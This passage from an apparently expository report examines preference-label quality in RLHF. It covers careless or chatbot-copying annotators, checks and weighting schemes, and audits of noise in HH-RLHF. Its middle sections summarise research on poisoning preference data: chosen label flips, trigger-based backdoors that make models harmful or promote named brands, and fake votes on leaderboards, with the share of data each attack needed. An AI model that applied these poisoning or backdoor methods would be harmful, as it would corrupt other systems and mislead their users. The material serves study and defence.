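AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* suggests that such complaints are common. In its survey of 160 US data workers, more than half of those who had an estimated time for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. The respondents did many kinds of data work, so the survey doesn't measure how often people rush preference labels. AWU-CWA is a union that campaigns on these issues, and dissatisfied workers may have been more likely to respond.

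The best-known report of outright spam concerns written work. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarizes an Inc. magazine investigation of a Scale AI project for Google. According to internal documents from March 2023 to April 2024, contractors submitted gibberish, false information and reasoning written by ChatGPT. A former manager said the company once added 800 spammers to his team. Scale AI called the story inaccurate and said it had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers. Landymore's account doesn't mention preference labels.

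In September 2026, Cox reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor shared what appeared to be their termination letter and admitted using AI because they "needed a little boost". Two of Cox's sources worked for Mercor, a company that supplies such contractors. Mercor said its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

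Contractors on one of the OpenAI projects rate and critique ChatGPT's responses. This human feedback doesn't necessarily involve choosing between two responses, and Cox doesn't say whether the people who lost their jobs had used AI to make such choices. That would be hard to detect, because reviewers look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work, and they can check only the timing when a contractor just clicks on one of two responses.

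Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox about either ignoring the responses and choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst one. This is the clearest admission of careless preference labeling in these reports, although it comes from one anonymous person. Picking the worst response on purpose is sabotage and does more harm than choosing at random.

### Checking individual annotators

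Timing logs are easy to collect and can catch people who answer faster than anyone could read. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends reviewing unusually fast work and avoiding pay schemes that penalize careful thought. But speed is a poor guide to quality among people who do read. In the Setswana study, students were just as quick on tweets they disagreed about as on those they agreed about. In PreferRead, annotators who disagreed with each other had read slightly more slowly than those who agreed, probably because difficult pairs take longer. A developer who simply rewards slow work could end up paying annotators for idle time.

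Planted questions, whose answers the developer already knows, measure accuracy directly. If the developer plants ten clear pairs and requires at least nine correct answers, someone who tosses a coin passes about 1% of the time. An annotator who judges half the pairs carefully and guesses on the rest passes 24% of the time, and one with a 5% error rate passes 91% of the time. The shorter response should be correct in some of the pairs, or someone who always picks the longer one will pass. Workers may also learn to recognize planted questions, so Hata and colleagues wrote 11,290 of them for one experiment.

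Having experts check ordinary labels takes much more work. On close pairs, a careful annotator and a careful expert agree only slightly more than half the time, as do one person's repeated answers. When 95% of people prefer one response, the annotator and expert agree about 90% of the time. Liu and colleagues calculated that, for three of four preference datasets, experts would need to check 100 to 500 labels from each annotator to identify careless annotators with reasonable confidence. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the exact share of people who prefer each response is known. A company with that much expert time could have the experts label the data instead.

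Liu and colleagues therefore prefer the repeated questions described earlier. In their model, the chance of getting the same answer is

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\eta\,(1-\delta)$$

where δ is the chance that an annotator who judged the pair carefully the first time can only guess the second time. This test doesn't require the annotator and the expert to have the same tastes. But it can't separate carelessness from changes of mind. Du's annotators gave the same answer 73% of the time when they chose between the same two responses a week later. By this formula, they could have been careful on only 46% of pairs and never changed their minds, or careful on every pair and unable to repeat their judgment on 54% of them.

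A developer can also tie pay to these checks. Liu and colleagues compared a single bonus for passing a threshold with pay that rises in proportion to the score. In their model, the developer does worse with imperfect checks than it would if it could see each annotator's effort directly. Quadrupling the number of checks shrinks this gap to about a quarter of its size with proportional pay, but only to a little under half with the single bonus.

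People may not respond to such incentives by trying harder. Hata and colleagues randomly assigned 1,134 workers to tasks that required either 70% or 96% accuracy on planted questions. The stricter requirement did not significantly affect their accuracy. Of the 267 workers who had the stricter requirement and could see their scores, 200 stopped working after falling below the threshold. A strict standard may therefore improve a dataset mainly by driving out less accurate annotators, at least on simple tasks like these.

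None of these studies tested whether limiting session length improves preference labels. Hata and colleagues cite US Air Force research in which performance kept falling during long mandatory shifts, and suggest that crowd workers avoid this by taking breaks when they are tired. If so, limits would help most where annotators have fixed hours or quotas. A developer could look for the right limit by spreading planted questions throughout the day. If 100 annotators each answered two planted questions an hour, the developer would have 200 answers for each hour of the shift, which is enough to notice the average error rate rising from 5% to 20% but not to tell which annotators are tired.

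### Weighting annotators by reliability

If several people judge each pair, the developer can give more weight to the reliable ones. Someone who is wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others, deserves a weight of

$$w = \log\frac{1-e}{e}$$

This weight is 2.2 for an error rate of 10% and 0.85 for 30%. One annotator with a 10% error rate should therefore outvote two with 30%, whose weights add up to 1.7, but not three, whose weights add up to 2.5. An annotator who chooses at random gets a weight of zero. Anyone who is wrong more than half the time gets a negative weight, so their vote counts for the response they rejected.

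Usually nobody knows the error rates. The Dawid-Skene method, published in 1979 and later adapted by RE-PO, estimates them from the labels:

1. Take the majority vote on each pair as a provisional answer.
2. Estimate each annotator's error rate from how often they disagree with the provisional answers.
3. Calculate each annotator's weight and add up the weights for each response. The difference between the two totals, put through the logistic function, gives the probability that each response is the right answer.
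4. Estimate the error rates again, using these probabilities in place of the provisional answers, and repeat until the results stop changing.

If three annotators with true error rates of 10%, 30% and 30% label a large number of pairs, a simple majority vote is wrong on 13.2% of them. The first estimates of the annotators' error rates are 13%, 21% and 21%. The weaker two look better than they are because their own votes help decide the majority. Further rounds bring the estimates close to the true rates. The most reliable annotator then outweighs the other two combined, and the share of wrong answers falls to 10%.

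The full method estimates a separate error rate for each kind of mistake, such as choosing the response on the left when the one on the right is better. It needs many labels from each annotator and several annotators per pair, which many preference datasets don't have. Like RE-PO, it can also rate annotators as unreliable when they just have unusual tastes.

### When agreement rewards the wrong people

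The Dawid-Skene method assumes that annotators make their mistakes independently. Return to the five annotators, three of whom use the same chatbot. Agreement makes the chatbot users look much better than they are:

| | True error rate | Average agreement with the other four | Error rate estimated by Dawid-Skene |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Each annotator using the chatbot | 10% | 87% | 0% |
| Each annotator working honestly | 20% | 72.5% | 26% |

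The three chatbot users always form the majority, so the chatbot's answers become the provisional answers in the first step, and these users appear to make no mistakes. The honest annotators appear worse than they are, because each correct disagreement with the chatbot counts as an error. Repeating the steps doesn't help, since the weights now favor the chatbot's answers even more strongly. A developer who dismissed the two annotators with the lowest agreement would remove the honest ones and keep only the chatbot's labels.

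The same thing happens without cheating if most annotators share a bias toward longer answers, or if stress shifts their judgments in the same direction, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest. Annotators who resist the bias disagree with the majority and lose influence.

Planted questions and repeated questions may not catch chatbot users either, because a good chatbot will get obvious answers right and will often give the same answer twice. The developer could instead plant pairs that popular chatbots are known to get wrong. In the example, an honest annotator would make the same mistake as the chatbot on about 20% of such pairs, while someone copying its answers would do so every time. If people's mistakes are independent of the chatbot's, an honest annotator would make the same mistake on six or more of ten pairs less than 1% of the time.

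But people can fall for the same persuasive wrong answers as a chatbot, so a match is a reason to look further, not proof of cheating. A reading log like PreferRead's would provide separate evidence, since someone who copies a chatbot's choice may never have uncovered most of the text.

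## Labels flipped on purpose

Someone who poisons labels chooses which ones to set or alter so that the trained model will behave in a certain way. By contrast, a contractor who copies a chatbot's choices wants the pay without the work and doesn't care what the model learns.

Whether a label is poisoned therefore depends on the annotator's motive, which doesn't appear in the data. Suppose two annotators both choose a response that praises a car maker, one because they like the cars and the other because the company pays them. Their labels look identical. The paid annotator's label may even be correct by the target judgment, if the response that praises the company is better. Strategic voting also fits the definition. In the earlier example with three options, the 60% who falsely claimed to prefer C to B were poisoning labels, although they only wanted their sincere favorite to win.

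### Who can change what

The damage an attacker can do depends on which parts of the data they can reach:

| Attacker | What they can change | What usually stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Paid annotator | Labels on the pairs they receive | Prompts, responses and other people's labels |
| User who gives feedback | Their own prompts and ratings | The model's responses and other people's ratings |
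| Supplier of a dataset | Prompts, responses and labels | How the developer trains and tests the model |
| Operator of a training platform | The whole dataset and the training itself | Tests that the developer runs elsewhere |
| Voter on a public leaderboard | Their own prompts and votes | Which models appear in a comparison |

*Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how an attacker could flip preference labels by signing up for annotation work, bribing existing annotators, opening fake user accounts, or infecting users' devices with software that submits false choices. All of these methods take money or effort, so the attacker can flip only some of the labels.

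Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, say the most realistic attacker is a malicious annotator who can change only labels. A training platform has far more power. Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, imagine a developer who wants to reduce hate speech and uploads preference data to a platform that secretly reverses the labels on that subject. They trained two small reward models on such data. When all the targeted labels were reversed, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 59.1% for one model and from 66.7% to 63.4% for the other. When half were reversed, the second model reached 66.0%, a drop that a developer could easily attribute to chance.

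An attacker who wants to make a model worse in general can pick the worse response every time, but planted questions will soon expose them. An attacker who wants to promote a company or a political view can pass those checks by labeling honestly on every other subject.

A third goal is to create a backdoor, which is behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a certain word or phrase, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model seems normal. The attacker needs training prompts that contain the trigger, so an annotator who can change only labels would find this hard. It is easier for dataset suppliers, platforms and users who write their own prompts.

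### Why a few chosen flips do more than many random ones

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 labels, of which 300 compare a favorable statement about a company with an unfavorable one. If 1% of all labels flip at random, we expect three of the 300 to be wrong, which will hardly affect how the reward model scores statements about the company. An attacker who flips all 300 changes only 0.3% of the dataset, but makes every label about the company wrong. Random flips would have to corrupt half of the whole dataset to make even half of those 300 labels wrong.

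Flipping some pairs also has more influence than flipping others. The pull on the score gap doesn't explain this difference, because a flip changes the pull by the same amount at every gap. In the earlier example, with a gap of 2.2, the forces of 0.1 and 0.9 act in opposite directions, so a flip changes the pull by their sum, which is 1 whatever the gap.

In a simple reward model, the score is a weighted sum of features of the response, and a label pulls on each weight in proportion to how much the two responses differ in that feature. Flipping a label therefore does almost nothing when the responses are nearly identical, and much more when they differ a lot. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) prove the corresponding result for a simplified form of DPO in which each response's log-probability is a weighted sum of fixed features, apart from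 a constant for the prompt. In that setting, flipping a label changes its pull by the same amount throughout training, so someone who has the dataset can calculate the change in advance.

The direction of each flip's effect matters as well as its size. If 100 flips of strength 1 all push the weights the same way, their total effect is 100, but if they push in unrelated directions, it is only about 10, because most of the pushes cancel or don't reinforce each other. Random flips do consistently shrink the score gaps, but they don't favor any particular company or view.

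### Promoting or demoting one response

Wu and colleagues tested how many labels must be flipped to change how a reward model scores a chosen target. In one test, they used a reward model built on LLaMA-7B and trained on about 30,000 pairs labeled for harmlessness. They tried either to promote the response that a clean reward model scored lowest or to demote the one it scored highest. Flipping 0.3% of the labels, or about 90, achieved each goal 100% of the time. Accuracy on test data barely changed.

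That is the most alarming figure in the paper, but it comes from a single run on an unusual dataset. Wu and colleagues point out that the dataset has a limited set of prompts and responses, many of them repeated. An attacker can therefore find many labels for responses nearly identical to the target. They also tested only the reward model, so the result doesn't show how a language model trained against it would behave.

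Other data were harder to poison. In three tasks with simulated robots, flipping 10% of the labels promoted the target about 90% of the time in one task and a little over half the time in the other two. Random flips had little effect. On Amazon product reviews, flipping 5% of the labels was enough for complete success against a neural network, while a simpler linear model took 10%.

### Behavior that appears only on a trigger

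The best-known early demonstration of a backdoor is Rando and Tramèr's *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, first posted in 2023. They poisoned preference data so that a trigger would make a language model give harmful answers on any subject. They trained their models with a separate reward model and PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that most early RLHF projects used. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues report in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (2025) that this attack required poisoning at least 4% of the data, and that choosing pairs with a large gap in reward did not make it more efficient.

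Pathmanathan and colleagues found that choosing the pairs carefully makes a large difference for DPO. They used 42,537 pairs about harmlessness from Anthropic's dataset and three models with about 7 billion parameters. In one condition they poisoned random pairs, and in another they poisoned the pairs that they expected to influence training most. GPT-4 then rated how harmful the responses to triggered prompts were, from 1 to 5. For Llama 2 7B after five passes through the data, the average ratings were:

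| Share of pairs poisoned | Random pairs | Chosen pairs |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

By this measure, about 212 chosen pairs, or 0.5% of the data, did as much harm as a random 4%. On a second measure, based on a clean reward model, the chosen 0.5% had a somewhat smaller effect than the random 4% (2.46 against 3.02). The ratings are also noisy, since poisoning 5% at random appears less harmful than poisoning 4%.

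To choose the pairs, the researchers needed the full dataset and a model already trained on clean data. Their choices also didn't always carry over to other models. Of the 0.5% of pairs that most influenced each model, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B had 22% in common, while Llama 2 7B shared almost none with either. An attacker who has to guess which model the developer will train would lose much of the advantage of choosing pairs this way.

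Making the model harmful in general, without a trigger, was much harder. Poisoning 25% of the data with selected pairs had about the same effect as poisoning 50% at random, and the researchers consider 25% impractical for a real attacker. More passes through the data and a weaker KL penalty both strengthened the backdoor.

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, compared 21 open models. In one attack, a trigger was supposed to make the model mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. This went beyond flipping labels, because the researchers had a language model rewrite the preferred responses to include the name. They poisoned 3% of the pairs. The table shows how much more often three families of models mentioned the chosen names when the prompt contained the trigger, in percentage points and averaged over the four names:

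| Model family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen-2.5 (7 and 14 billion parameters) | 31.0 | 78.3 |
| Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion) | 66.9 | 12.0 |
| Yi-1.5 (6 and 9 billion) | 2.3 | 0.7 |

So a larger model is not reliably safer or more vulnerable. The results also varied a lot with the name. Llama-3-8B mentioned Trump 86 points more often but Tesla only 6 points more often. Most of the poisoned models behaved almost normally without the trigger.

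In another attack, the researchers reversed labels on 5% of the pairs and added a trigger to their prompts. This made triggered responses 21 to 58 points less helpful, depending on the model, but at most 12 points less honest. The effect could also spread beyond the exact trigger. After training on poisoned prompts that gave the current year as 2024 or 2025, Llama-3-8B was also much less helpful when a prompt gave the year as 2026 or 2027, although neither year had appeared in training. Paraphrases of a trigger also worked, but far less well than the original.

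Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can change a model substantially, but their measurements support this less clearly. They found that the logarithm of the mention rate rises linearly with the share of poisoned data. For Llama-3-8B and Tesla, their fitted line starts at a rate of 0.06%, and each extra percentage point of poisoned data multiplies the rate by about four. Poisoning 0.1% of the data would then raise the rate only to 0.07%. On this line, the damage becomes serious only once the attacker poisons several percent of the data.

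### The smallest number of flips

Experiments show that a particular attack worked, but a developer would also like to know whether an attack with fewer flips would work. Kusaka and colleagues derive upper and lower limits on the number of flips an attacker needs to make a reward model reach a chosen set of scores. Their main point is that different sets of flips can have the same effect. For example, if the responses in one pair differ twice as much in every feature as those in each of two other pairs, and in the same direction, flipping that pair's label can replace flipping the other two. An attacker can find more of these substitutions when there are more labels for each feature of the model.

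They tested this on an earlier attack that flips 5% of labels to make a model write longer answers. On HH-RLHF, which has 160,800 pairs, they could achieve a similar goal with 20% to 30% fewer flips, depending on the model. The reduction was 8% to 13% on a dataset of 73,907 pairs, and there was no reduction on one with only 3,820 pairs.

On HH-RLHF, using fewer flips weakened the attack. For the smallest model, Phi-3.5-mini, the attack with 30% fewer flips made answers 27% longer, compared with 55% for the original attack. For Llama-2-13B, the figures were 127% and 163%. The reduced attack would still need about 5,600 flips. A real attacker would probably need more, because the theory assumes that the attacker can read the whole labeled dataset and that the reward model learns perfectly from it.

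Yang and colleagues look for conditions under which no attack of a given size can work. Let $B$ be the largest change in pull that any one flip can cause, and let μ measure the greatest overlap between the directions of any two pairs, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for parallel. The combined effect of $K$ flips can't exceed

$$B\sqrt{K + \mu K(K-1)}$$

With $B$ at 1 and 100 flips, this limit is 10 if μ is 0, 33 if μ is 0.1, and 100 if μ is 1. If the attacker's goal needs a total change of 40 and μ is 0.1, the developer can be certain that 100 flips won't achieve it.

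This formula may not guarantee much protection for a real dataset. Since μ depends on the two most similar pairs, a single near-duplicate brings μ close to 1, and the limit then reduces to $K$ times the strongest flip. A diverse dataset may still be hard to attack, but the formula can't be used to prove that it is.

The paper also includes two methods for finding effective flips. The researchers tested them on 50 pairs from a public dataset by choosing seven flips and using their combined effect as the target. Both methods recovered all seven. This shows that the search works at this size, but because the researchers knew in advance that a solution existed, the test doesn't measure how often flips could achieve a goal that a real attacker cares about.

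### Votes on a public leaderboard

On Arena, users vote between two anonymous models, and the votes determine a public ranking. A company could use fake votes to raise its model's rank without changing the model. The votes can also become training data, as they did for one of the reward models Wen and colleagues used, so fake votes could affect later models too.

The anonymity is supposed to prevent this, but it fails if a voter can recognize a model's responses. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) identified the model behind a response more than 95% of the time. Using an offline simulation of the site, they estimated that roughly a thousand votes would be enough to move a chosen model up or down the ranking if the site had no bot protection or other defenses.

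If a model has won half of its 10,000 comparisons, another 1,000 votes in its favor would raise its win rate to 54.5%. That could move it up several places on a leaderboard where neighboring models are nearly tied. A thousand votes from someone who couldn't recognize the model would, on average, barely change its win rate.

Zhao and colleagues found that a model's rank could change by up to five places if 10% of the votes were bad. Either careless or hostile voters could cause such shifts, so a sudden change in rank doesn't prove manipulation.

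When Huang and colleagues began working with Arena's developers, the site already used a service that blocks automated traffic, limited how fast people could vote, and tried to detect malicious users. The developers were also adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from bots. The researchers calculate that these measures make an attack substantially more expensive. The measures protect better against one person posing as a thousand voters than against a company that asks a thousand real people to vote.

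### Known cases

None of these papers reports a confirmed case of someone poisoning the preference data behind a deployed model. The researchers carried out their attacks on research datasets or in simulations. The closest thing to a real case comes from an anonymous contractor who told Cox about deliberately picking the worst response, but there is no evidence that this changed how any model behaves.

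The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, since outsiders can't check data that developers keep private. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, successful attacks left accuracy almost unchanged, so a developer might not notice one either.

### Controlling who can change labels

A developer can make poisoning harder before training starts by limiting how many labels each person gives. The limit works much better if the developer also assigns pairs at random. Suppose 200 annotators each give 500 of the 100,000 labels in the earlier example. With random assignment, a hostile annotator will give only one or two of the 300 labels about the company. If annotators can choose their own tasks, the same person could give all 300 and stay within their quota.

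The table of harm ratings suggests the same thing. One annotator in this example controls 0.5% of the data, the share Pathmanathan and colleagues needed for their strongest small attack. But they picked those pairs from the entire dataset. An annotator who is assigned a random 0.5% is closer to the condition with random pairs, where poisoning 0.5% had no visible effect.

Per-account limits fail if one person controls many accounts, so the developer also has to check annotators' identities. With ten hostile accounts, the attacker would see about 15 of the 300 labels. Collecting several labels per pair also helps, as in the earlier example of one hostile annotator among five.

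None of this restrains a dataset supplier or a training platform. To guard against a supplier, the developer can record who gave each label and when, and ask other people to judge a sample again. The sample needs enough labels on the targeted subject. If all 300 labels about the company are poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 from the whole dataset would contain about three of them, which would be easy to mistake for ordinary errors. A sample of 100 labels about the company would reveal the problem.

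A platform can reverse labels after the developer has checked them. To detect this, the developer could train a second reward model with different software and compare the two models' scores, paying most attention to subjects that someone might want to influence. For backdoors, Pathmanathan and colleagues recommend checking that nobody has altered the prompts, since a phrase that keeps appearing for no good reason may be a trigger.

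### Why anomaly detection misses poisoned labels

Several defenses work by finding examples that stand out from the rest of the data. They come mostly from image classification research, where poisoned examples often form a distinct group inside the model. Pathmanathan and colleagues found no such separation in language models, even when 5% of the data was poisoned and the backdoor worked well. They also grouped examples by their effect on training. The few groups that were mostly poisoned pairs had only one to five members, so removing them would have made little difference.

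Another approach removes labels that differ sharply from the model's predictions. This can work against scattered mistakes, but poisoned labels form a consistent pattern that the model can learn. If every label about a company favors it, the model soon learns to predict this, and an honest label would be the one that differs. When Pathmanathan and colleagues removed the 10% of labels that least matched the model's predictions, they missed most of the poisoned labels.

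Removing the least surprising 10% worked better in one case, catching 60% of the poisoned pairs. A trigger marks these pairs, which probably makes them easy for the model to fit. But this filter missed most of the poisoned pairs when the researchers had selected them in other ways, and it also removes correct labels that the model has learned well.

Wu and colleagues had somewhat more success with ALIBI, a method that adds random noise to the labels and then corrects for it. On the Amazon reviews, with 10% of labels flipped, it reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to about 60% for promotion and 40% for demotion. On the language-model data, neither ALIBI nor the other defenses they tried had a significant effect, even though the attacker had flipped only 0.3% of the labels.

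Robust DPO, which corrects for random flips, did not help much either. Fu and colleagues found that a trigger lowered the quality of Llama-2-7B's responses by an average of 28.6 points with robust DPO and 30.0 with plain DPO. IPO, a relative of DPO designed to overfit less, did best of the five methods they compared, with a drop of 22.7 points.

Correcting for random flips can even increase the effect of a poisoned label. With an assumed flip rate of 20%, the correction multiplies the effect of changing a label by 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.67. This is right for honest labels, because it restores the strength they lose on average to random flips. But a label that the attacker sets after the random flips hasn't been weakened, so the correction exaggerates its effect.

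A developer can protect annotators' privacy by flipping some of their labels at random, so that no single record reveals what a person chose. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* proves, for simple linear models, that learning is harder if an attacker changes labels after this step than before it. A developer who uses this method should therefore guard the randomized labels at least as carefully as the originals.

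### Guarantees against the worst case

A developer can limit the damage that any set of flips could do without identifying the poisoned labels. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, October 2026) describes one such method, called Trim-K. The developer chooses $K$, the largest number of labels that an attacker could have flipped, and scores each pair's influence by how much its two responses differ. They then remove the $K$ pairs with the highest scores and train with DPO on the rest. Flipping a label doesn't change how much the responses differ, so an attacker can't use flips to keep a pair from being removed.

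The removed pairs are often correct, so the method discards good data even when nobody has attacked the dataset. A softer version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight.

The paper proves a limit on how far training on the attacked data can depart from plain DPO on clean data. Suppose the attacker can flip the labels on 500 of 10,000 pairs. The 500 most influential pairs have an average score of 1.5, and the next pair has a score of 0.5. With plain DPO, the attacker can shift the average pull by at most 500 × 1.5/10,000, or 0.075. Trimming 500 pairs lowers this limit to 500 × 0.5/9,500, or 0.026. But under the paper's general formula, removing those pairs could itself shift the pull by up to 0.1, for a total of 0.126.

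The guaranteed limit is therefore worse with Trim-K than without it. This holds beyond the example, because the general formula for the harm from trimming always includes the full effect the attacker could have had on plain DPO. In practice the harm can be much smaller, if the model learns nearly the same thing from the remaining pairs as it would have from the removed ones. Yang and colleagues state that their limits don't rank the methods, so it takes experiments to find out whether trimming helps.

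They tested it on 160,000 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset and flipped 30% of the labels, which they describe as a severe stress test and not an estimate of what real attackers do. They measured the KL divergence between the model trained on clean data and the one trained on attacked data, so lower is better:

| Attack | Comparison method | Soft version of Trim-K | Trim-K |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
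| Flips on the most influential pairs | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.018 |
| Flips chosen to reach a particular target model | 0.1296 | 0.1232 | 0.1176 |

The baseline in the first row is plain DPO. In the second row, all three methods include a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the differences between them show what trimming adds beyond that penalty.

The strong first result came from a test that favored the defense. The attack concentrates on exactly the kind of pair that the defense removes, and the developer knew how many labels the attacker had flipped. Trimming reduced the divergence by only 9% against an attacker with a specific target, who has no reason to prefer the pairs with the highest scores.

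These were also very simple models, with 384 fixed features for each response. The guarantees apply only to models of this kind, and the researchers describe their tests on small neural networks as preliminary. In a full language model, both the features and the influence of each pair change during training.

Choosing $K$ may be the larger obstacle. If the attacker flips more than $K$ labels, the guarantee no longer holds, and if the developer sets $K$ too high, they throw away good data. The developer can get a reasonable figure by limiting how many labels each annotator gives. If each of 200 annotators gives 500 labels and the developer believes that at most five are hostile, $K$ is 2,500, or 2.5% of the data. But the versions of Trim-K with the added penalty beat plain DPO consistently only when the attacker had flipped 20% to 30% of the labels. With smaller attacks, the defense could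 do more harm than good. The attacks that worry developers most, such as promoting one response with 0.3% of the labels or planting a backdoor with 0.5%, are far below that range.

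## What audits of real preference datasets find

A developer who removes suspicious labels or corrects for flipped ones has to guess how many labels are wrong. Real datasets don't include the correct labels, so auditors compare each label with something else, such as another person's choice, a language model's choice or a reward model's score. This measures how often the two disagree, but papers often report the result as an error rate, which is a much stronger claim.

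### How often people agree

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites two agreement rates from the early years of RLHF. OpenAI's annotators for InstructGPT agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowd workers who labeled HH-RLHF on about 63%. Random labeling would produce 50% agreement.

The 63% agreement between researchers and workers is consistent with very different error rates. If the researchers were always right, the workers were wrong on 37% of pairs. If both sides made independent mistakes at the same rate $e$ on every pair, then $2e(1-e) = 0.37$, and each was wrong on just under 25%. If every disagreement came from a difference in taste, nobody was wrong. Mistakes that both sides share don't lower the agreement rate, so the error rate could be above 37%. For InstructGPT, assuming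 equal and independent mistakes gives an error rate of about 16%.

Some newer agreement figures are higher. In *TaP* (2025), which presents a method for generating preference data with language models, agreement between human annotators approached 80%. The language models agreed with each other on more than 90% of pairs. They may have been more accurate than the people or made the same mistakes.

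Agreement within HelpSteer3 is harder to interpret. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which used this dataset to train a reward model, describes 40,000 pairs with preferences on a scale from −3 to 3. As noted earlier, the dataset includes only the three judgments of each pair that agreed most, which exaggerates agreement. If five people each tossed a coin to choose between two responses, at least three would always agree. A seven-point scale reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. To measure agreement properly, an auditor also needs the discarded judgments.

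None of these figures shows how often annotators agree with themselves. Measuring this requires repeated questions and a way to match answers to annotators, but HH-RLHF contains only the chosen and rejected text for each pair. Estimates exist for PRISM and PluriHarms, where *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found that individual annotators gave quite different scores to similar prompts.

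### The range of 19% to 37%

Gao, Alon and Metzler write that 19% to 37% of crowd workers' preferences are noisy, meaning that they differ from a ground truth such as expert judgment. They take the range from a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues of MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots. In that study, two human judges agreed on 81% of votes excluding ties and 63% including them. The 19% and 37% are the corresponding rates of disagreement.

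So the range describes how often two people disagreed, and much of the upper figure comes from cases where one of them called a tie. If both made independent mistakes at the same rate, a 19% disagreement rate would mean that each was wrong about 11% of the time.

The same table in Gao, Alon and Metzler's paper lists "noise" of 15% to 41% for AI judges and reward models. These figures, too, come from comparing two imperfect sources. When a reward model disagrees with about 36% of the labels in Meta's data, either the model or the labels could be wrong.

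### Reward models against the labels

Im and Li report a concern that more than 25% of HH-RLHF is noise, citing two audits that measured how often reward models contradict the labels.

Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order, and averaged the score gap between the chosen and rejected responses. For about 25% of the training pairs, the average gap was negative, meaning the models scored the rejected response higher on average even though they had trained on the human label. GPT-4 then labeled a separate validation set. Its labels matched the human labels on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the largest positive gaps, 54.4% of pairs with gaps near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the most negative gaps.

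*How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) compared preference labels with the judgments of eight public reward models that had scored well on RewardBench. All eight disagreed with the label on 7.1% of pairs, and five to seven disagreed on another 18.7%. In one pair where all eight disagreed with the label, a user had asked what to buy their dog for Christmas. The annotator preferred a response that suggested talking with the dog and letting it say what it needs over one that recommended a dog bed and toys.

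Three members of the researchers' lab relabeled 160 of the pairs to find out what caused the contradictions. Unlike the original annotators, they could label both responses good or both bad. A majority of them preferred the rejected response in about 25% of the pairs and called both responses bad in another 25%.

We can't apply these percentages to the whole dataset, because Yeh and colleagues took 40 pairs from each of four levels of agreement. Pairs whose labels all eight models contradicted make up a quarter of the sample but only 7.1% of HH-RLHF. Among the pairs at this level where the new annotators also opposed the label, the researchers classed 64% of the labels as plain mistakes. The rest involved taste, different criteria or two bad responses. Even if 64% of all the labels at this level were plain mistakes, they would make up less than 5% of the dataset. Mistakes at the other levels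 would add to that, but the researchers don't estimate how many.

The "both bad" answers help explain why contradictions were more common in the harmlessness data (39%) than in the helpfulness data (21%). If both responses explain how to cheat on an exam, an annotator who has to pick one may choose on trivial grounds, and a reward model can't be expected to match that choice.

The 25% figure doesn't prove a 25% error rate, because differences in preference could produce it too. Suppose that on every pair, 75% of careful people prefer one response, and one person chosen at random gives the label. A reward model that always picks the majority's favorite will contradict 25% of the labels, and two people will agree on 62.5% of pairs (0.75² + 0.25²). Both figures are very close to those for HH-RLHF, yet nobody in this example has made a mistake. The two figures would be exactly the same if everyone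 had the same preferences but chose the wrong response 25% of the time.

Wang and colleagues also found that reversing the labels on the most doubtful 20% of the data made those pairs much more useful for training, and they take this as confirmation that the labels were noisy. But they selected these pairs because the labels contradicted the pattern in the rest of the data. Sincere minority preferences would contradict that pattern too, and reversing them would also make the data more consistent.

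### Where reward models and people part ways

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, looked more closely at the contradictions. They compared two versions of a small open reward model, one trained only on other datasets and one trained on HH-RLHF as well. Training on HH-RLHF raised agreement with its labels from 57% to 74%, which left 26% of pairs where the model still scored the rejected response higher. GPT-4 Turbo then judged the helpfulness and harmlessness of the responses:

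| Reward model before training on HH-RLHF | Reward model after training | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with the human label |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Matched the label | Matched the label | 48% | 86% |
| Contradicted the label | Matched the label | 26% | 74% |
| Contradicted the label | Contradicted the label | 18% | 34% |
| Matched the label | Contradicted the label | 8% | 47% |

The 18% of pairs where the reward model contradicted the human label both times are the best candidates for wrong labels, since GPT-4 Turbo's choice also differed from the human label on about two thirds of them. On the remaining third, its choice matched the human label, so the reward model may have been wrong. For the 8% of pairs where the reward model agreed with the label before training but not after, GPT-4 Turbo's choice matched the label about half the time, so the two responses may be close in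 quality.

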